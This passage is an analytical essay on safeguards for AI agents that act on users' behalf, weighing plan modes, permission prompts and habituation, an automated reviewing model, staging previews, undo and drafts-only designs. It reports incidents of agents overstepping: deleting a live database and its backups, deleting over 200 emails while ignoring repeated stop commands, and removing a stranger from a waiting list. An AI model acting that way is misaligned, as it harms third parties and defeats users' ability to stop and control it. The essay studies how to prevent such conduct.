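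Many requests are clear, however. If a user writes "Send Anna the draft I approved this morning", a mode that blocks sending only adds a step. Ambiguity therefore justifies a safeguard only for some requests.

### When a draft costs more than an action

A forgotten draft that misses the supplier's deadline can be as harmful as an unwanted email, and many unwanted actions do little harm. Sellen and colleagues point out that most mode errors on computers are minor inconveniences, which people can usually reverse in well-designed systems. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in Auto mode, where edits inside the project folder skip the reviewing model because users can inspect them in version control.

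The case for treating an unwanted action as worse than an unsent draft is strongest when the action affects other people. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system, and could not restore the member's place when asked to undo this. A person who forgets to send a draft at least had a chance to check it, but the gym member had never dealt with the agent or its user and had no such chance. This is a reason to give unwanted actions extra weight even when both errors waste the same amount of time.

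### Tesler and Raskin against modes

Research on pilots suggests that people lose track of hidden states, though nobody has yet measured this among agent users. If agent users do too, that weakens the argument for solving the problem with a plan mode, because the mode is one more state to track.

In 1981, Tesler defined a mode as a state of the interface that lasts for a time, belongs to no particular object and serves only to determine how the system interprets input. A plan mode fits that definition closely. Tesler traced many modes to the order of the parts within a command. In NLS, an early editor, people typed the letters for "delete word" and then clicked on the word. Because they specified the action first, the system had to stay in a mode until they selected the word.

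Tesler's own editor, Gypsy, reversed the order, so the user selected a word and then chose what to do with it. Users could correct a wrong selection by selecting another word, and they could undo a wrong command. In a 1981 study by Terry Roberts and Tom Moran, experienced Gypsy users took two-thirds as long as experienced NLS users to complete a set of editing tasks. The study compared whole editors, so the difference can't all be due to modes.

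A plan mode also puts the verb before the object, because the user chooses between drafting and acting before there is anything to act on. In Tesler's order, with the object first, the assistant would write an email and then show a Send button beside it. The button applies only to that email, so by his definition it isn't a mode.

Raskin's objection follows from his idea of the locus of attention, since someone thinking about suppliers isn't thinking about a toggle. In *Will Computers Ever Become Easy to Use?* (1997), Raskin compares adding colour to a failed interface to repairing a crumbling bridge with paint. In a set of design rules, *e-mail from Jef Raskin to Tom Gilb* (2002), he writes that a system should never lose a user's work, even if the user makes a mistake or forgets something. On this view, designers should focus on making mistakes recoverable.

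Separate modes can also cause new errors. A user who trusts plan mode may type "cancel Friday's delivery" more casually than they would in a product without modes, and if act mode is on, the agent sends the cancellation. A user who expects action while in plan mode can be left waiting for work that never started. After this happens a few times, they may leave act mode on permanently and lose any protection plan mode gave.

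Sellen and colleagues replied to Tesler that even supposedly modeless computers have modes. On the Macintosh desktop, typing normally does little, but it may rename a file if one is selected. They argued that interfaces called "modeless" often make their context clear and have modes that are easy to enter and leave. Similarly, an agent without a plan mode still has permission levels and connected accounts, and removing the plan mode toggle would only leave users with fewer clues about them.

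Tesler accepted that modes can be good when they support a metaphor, such as picking up a brush, and when the screen shows the current mode where the user is almost certain to be looking.

A designer can also influence which error is more common. Suppose the office assistant starts every request in plan mode, returns to it after each job, and has no sending tool until the user approves. Most confusion about the mode will then leave an email unsent. If act mode stays on until someone turns it off, or if plan mode is only an instruction to the model, adding plan mode could increase unwanted actions.

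### Permission prompts and the habit of approving

With permission prompts, the user doesn't have to remember which mode the assistant is in. They approve or reject each email just before the assistant would send it.

Users can still misread a confirmation prompt and approve the wrong action. Salon (2000) published an account by someone who meant to beam a memo from a handheld computer to a board member but picked "Delete Memo" from the menu. The writer misread the confirmation box as "Beam current memo?", clicked OK and lost the memo.

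Confirmation becomes less reliable when people see prompts repeatedly. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in its earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. How people respond to dangerous commands would be more informative.

Anthropic had a research vendor test this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command.

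| | Dangerous commands blocked |
| --- | --- |
| All testers | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Auto mode's reviewing model | 89% |

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also about to make Auto mode the default. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers blocked fewer commands later in a session, because the stakes didn't change. The decline fits habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have seen more of them, which would exaggerate the effect.

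People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. The 34 people who approved actions one at a time allowed 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. Seeing far fewer prompts than many coding-agent users do may have helped them, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

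Evidence of habituation also comes from real code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and later decisions on code written by agents. Approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, while reviewers put less effort into comments and the typical change stayed the same size. Over the same period, approval of code written by people fell. Some of the rise may be justified trust, but Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the combined evidence better.

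Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers check an agent's actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 percent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70 percent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly better at checking its actions. All of these findings rely on developers' own reports.

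Part of the problem is that confirmation prompts can leave out what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

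Permission prompts work better for supplier emails than for coding. A dialog can show the whole message in plain English, and an office may send only a few such messages a day. But if the assistant also asks before every file search, the prompt to send an email will look like all the others, and the user will soon be clicking Allow without reading.

Making a confirmation prompt harder to dismiss may not help much. In *Never Use a Warning When You Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, Aza Raskin discusses the game Guild Wars, which requires players to type a character's name to delete it. He argues that this makes them concentrate on the typing rather than on whether they want to delete the character. He offers no experiment to support this, but it is a plausible objection to asking users to type "SEND" before each email.

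### What makers now use instead of prompts

Many users already bypass the confirmation prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with Bypass permissions on. Its main alternative to that setting is Auto mode, which it introduced as a preview in March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit the project without further checks. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, which checks each one quickly, then checks more thoroughly only those it might block. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent.

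Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in Auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

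An automatic reviewer suits the hundreds of small commands in a coding session. It helps less with emails to suppliers, because a message cancelling a delivery isn't dangerous in itself. The reviewer would have to work out whether the user wanted to send it, and judging consent was the main weakness in the earlier test.

Letting users write rules in advance can also reduce prompts. In the experiment with the simulated day, some participants first wrote four rules for the agent. In the initial sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than approving actions one at a time. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain. With a mode switch, people also have to decide before they can see the action, but a plan mode at least shows them a proposal before the work begins.

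Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. This suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes, because people often reject a plan just to ask for a better one.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. They recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired of being asked. Repeatedly approving emails to suppliers therefore shouldn't give the assistant permanent permission to send them.

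### Previewing the result

With a staging area, the agent works on a copy, and nothing outside it changes until the user commits the changes. The office assistant would put both emails in a holding folder and mark the cancelled delivery on a copy of the schedule. The user would see all three changes together and could correct the date, remove one email or apply everything.

Staging differs from approving a plan because the user sees the result instead of a description of what the agent intends to do. A plan might correctly say "Email both suppliers about 12 June", and the agent might still write 19 June in one of the messages. With staging, the software can send exactly the text the user saw.

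*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent safeguards, finds that previews of file changes and abstract plans give users the most information. Most approval prompts in current products instead show a command on a single line. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve certain risky actions, such as destructive commands. Careful developers may be more likely both to inspect changes and to reject risky actions, but the result is consistent with the idea that a concrete change is easier to check than a command.

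Previews become less useful as they get longer. In the same survey, 55 percent of developers found large changes across several files difficult to review, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. A user can easily check a preview of two emails, but will probably read only the first few of 200 before applying them all.

Some work can't stay in a staging area. If the assistant needs the first supplier's answer before it can write to the second, it has to send the first message. The staged copy may also become outdated. A colleague could move Friday's delivery to Thursday while the user is reading the preview, so the software should check for conflicts before it applies the changes.

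### Undo and delayed sending

Aza Raskin's rule is "Never use a warning when you mean undo." A warning interrupts people every time, including the many times they are right, and they eventually dismiss it by habit. Undo lets people work by habit and spend extra time only when something goes wrong. If the assistant deletes the wrong line from the delivery schedule, restoring the line is easier than approving every edit beforehand.

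An email can't be taken back once a supplier has read it. Gmail's undo for sent mail works by holding each message for several seconds before sending it, as Andy Matuschak notes in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*. The delay helps people who notice a mistake as soon as they press Send. It helps much less when a user thinks plan mode is on, because they don't know that anything is about to be sent.

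An assistant could hold its emails longer than a mail program does, perhaps for ten minutes, and show a notice such as "Sending to two suppliers at 10:53" with a Cancel button. A ten-minute delay on Wednesday hardly matters for a delivery on Friday. A reader of Aza Raskin's article objected that delays would annoy people who use email for urgent business, so the user would also need a way to send at once. The delay doesn't protect a user who is away for an hour.

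Wang and colleagues argue that an operation can be undone only if it preserved what is needed to reverse it. In one incident they describe, a Cursor agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. An undo button in the chat window would have had nothing to restore. The developer has to make operations reversible beforehand, for example by keeping backups where the agent can't delete them.

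A stop button can't replace separate modes either. In another incident, an alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete emails from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

### Leaving the Send button in the mail program

The simplest way to keep the assistant from sending an unwanted email is to remove its ability to send email. It saves the two messages as drafts, which the user reads and sends from the mail program. This deliberately restores the manual step that chatbots once required.

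Producing a draft in every mode also prevents a mode error from sending anything. A user who is wrong about the mode and types "cancel Friday's delivery" gets only a draft. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about Operator's purchase of eggs. An agent that could only report would have returned a list instead of buying them.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and found some that let people take over the agent's workspace or individual steps. Some also have a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise while the agent works somewhere sensitive, such as a mailbox. The researchers warn that telling people to watch doesn't guarantee that they pay attention. A user who has to press Send may still get distracted, but the email won't go out until they press it.

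A separate Send button only works if someone is there to press it. Pressing it takes little effort with two suppliers, but the button defeats the purpose of an agent that answers routine mail overnight. It also makes forgotten drafts more likely, so the assistant should remind the user before the supplier's deadline.

### When separation is worth the effort

The remaining premise is that separation prevents enough harm to justify the trouble. A simple break-even rule is that it pays when

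Δp × L > f

Δp is the fall in the chance of an unwanted action per request, L is the loss from one unwanted action, and f is the extra effort per request. The table assumes that choosing or checking the mode takes 10 seconds. The numbers in this part are illustrative, because nobody has measured Δp for agent users.

| Unwanted action | Time to put it right | Fall in risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
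| A wrong edit that the user can undo | 30 seconds | 33% |
| A wrong date sent to a colleague | 10 minutes | 1.7% |
| A cancelled delivery that the office has to rebook | 2 hours | 0.14% |
| A lost order that takes two working days to replace | 16 hours | 0.017% |

The mode has to prevent about one unwanted action in every 720 requests for the cancelled delivery, but it would have to prevent one in three for the edit. That is possible only if the agent already gets at least a third of those requests wrong.

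Friction can add much more than 10 seconds. In the Excel experiment by Kumar and colleagues, planning added an average of 1.6 minutes to each task. To make up for that time, planning would have to lower the risk of a two-hour repair by about 1.3 percentage points. Some of the time also went into clarifying what people wanted, so not all of it was spent preventing unwanted actions.

The rule also leaves out the user who expects action and gets a plan. If *q* is the chance of that mistake and *M* is the time it wastes, separate modes save time overall when Δp × L > f + *q* × *M*. Suppose one request in a hundred leaves the user waiting an hour for work that hasn't started. That adds an average of 36 seconds to every request, more than three times the original friction, and raises the break-even point for the two-hour repair from 0.14 to 0.64 percent. If the assistant alerts the user within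 a minute, the added delay falls to an average of 0.6 seconds. A clear notice that work hasn't begun may therefore save more time than a faster mode switch.

The same calculation applies to permission prompts. Suppose one email in 200 is unwanted and a prompt takes five seconds to read. If users catch 17 percent of the unwanted emails, as the testers did with dangerous commands early in a session, prompting saves time overall only if an unwanted email wastes more than about 1.6 hours. If they catch only 5 percent, the threshold rises to 5.6 hours. People may catch unwanted emails far more often than dangerous commands, but habituation still makes each prompt less worthwhile.

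Δp also depends on the safeguards a product already has. If the assistant can only save drafts, a plan mode can't reduce unwanted emails any further, so its friction is justified only if it has some other benefit, such as better work.

Average repair time is a poor guide to rare disasters. The live database that Replit's agent deleted during a code freeze was recoverable, but 15 years of deleted family photographs may not be. The person who chooses the settings may also ignore harm to other people, such as a supplier or a stranger on a waiting list. When an action could be irreversible or harm others, a developer should restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on an estimate of Δp.

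One product can use different designs for different actions. Users seem open to this, since when Wu and colleagues asked about granting agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses asked for limits, visibility or reversibility. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, not the result of an experiment comparing all these designs.

| Kind of action | Example with the office assistant | Design that suits it | Main weakness |
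| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversible | Correcting one line in a schedule that keeps earlier versions | Act at once and offer undo | The user has to notice the mistake |
| Costly to reverse | Rearranging a month of deliveries in a shared schedule | An enforced plan mode, followed by a preview of the actual changes | The user may approve a long list without reading it |
| Irreversible | Emailing a supplier to cancel a delivery | Save a draft and leave Send to the user; if the assistant must send, use a rare prompt that shows the full message, then a delay | The message may go out too late |
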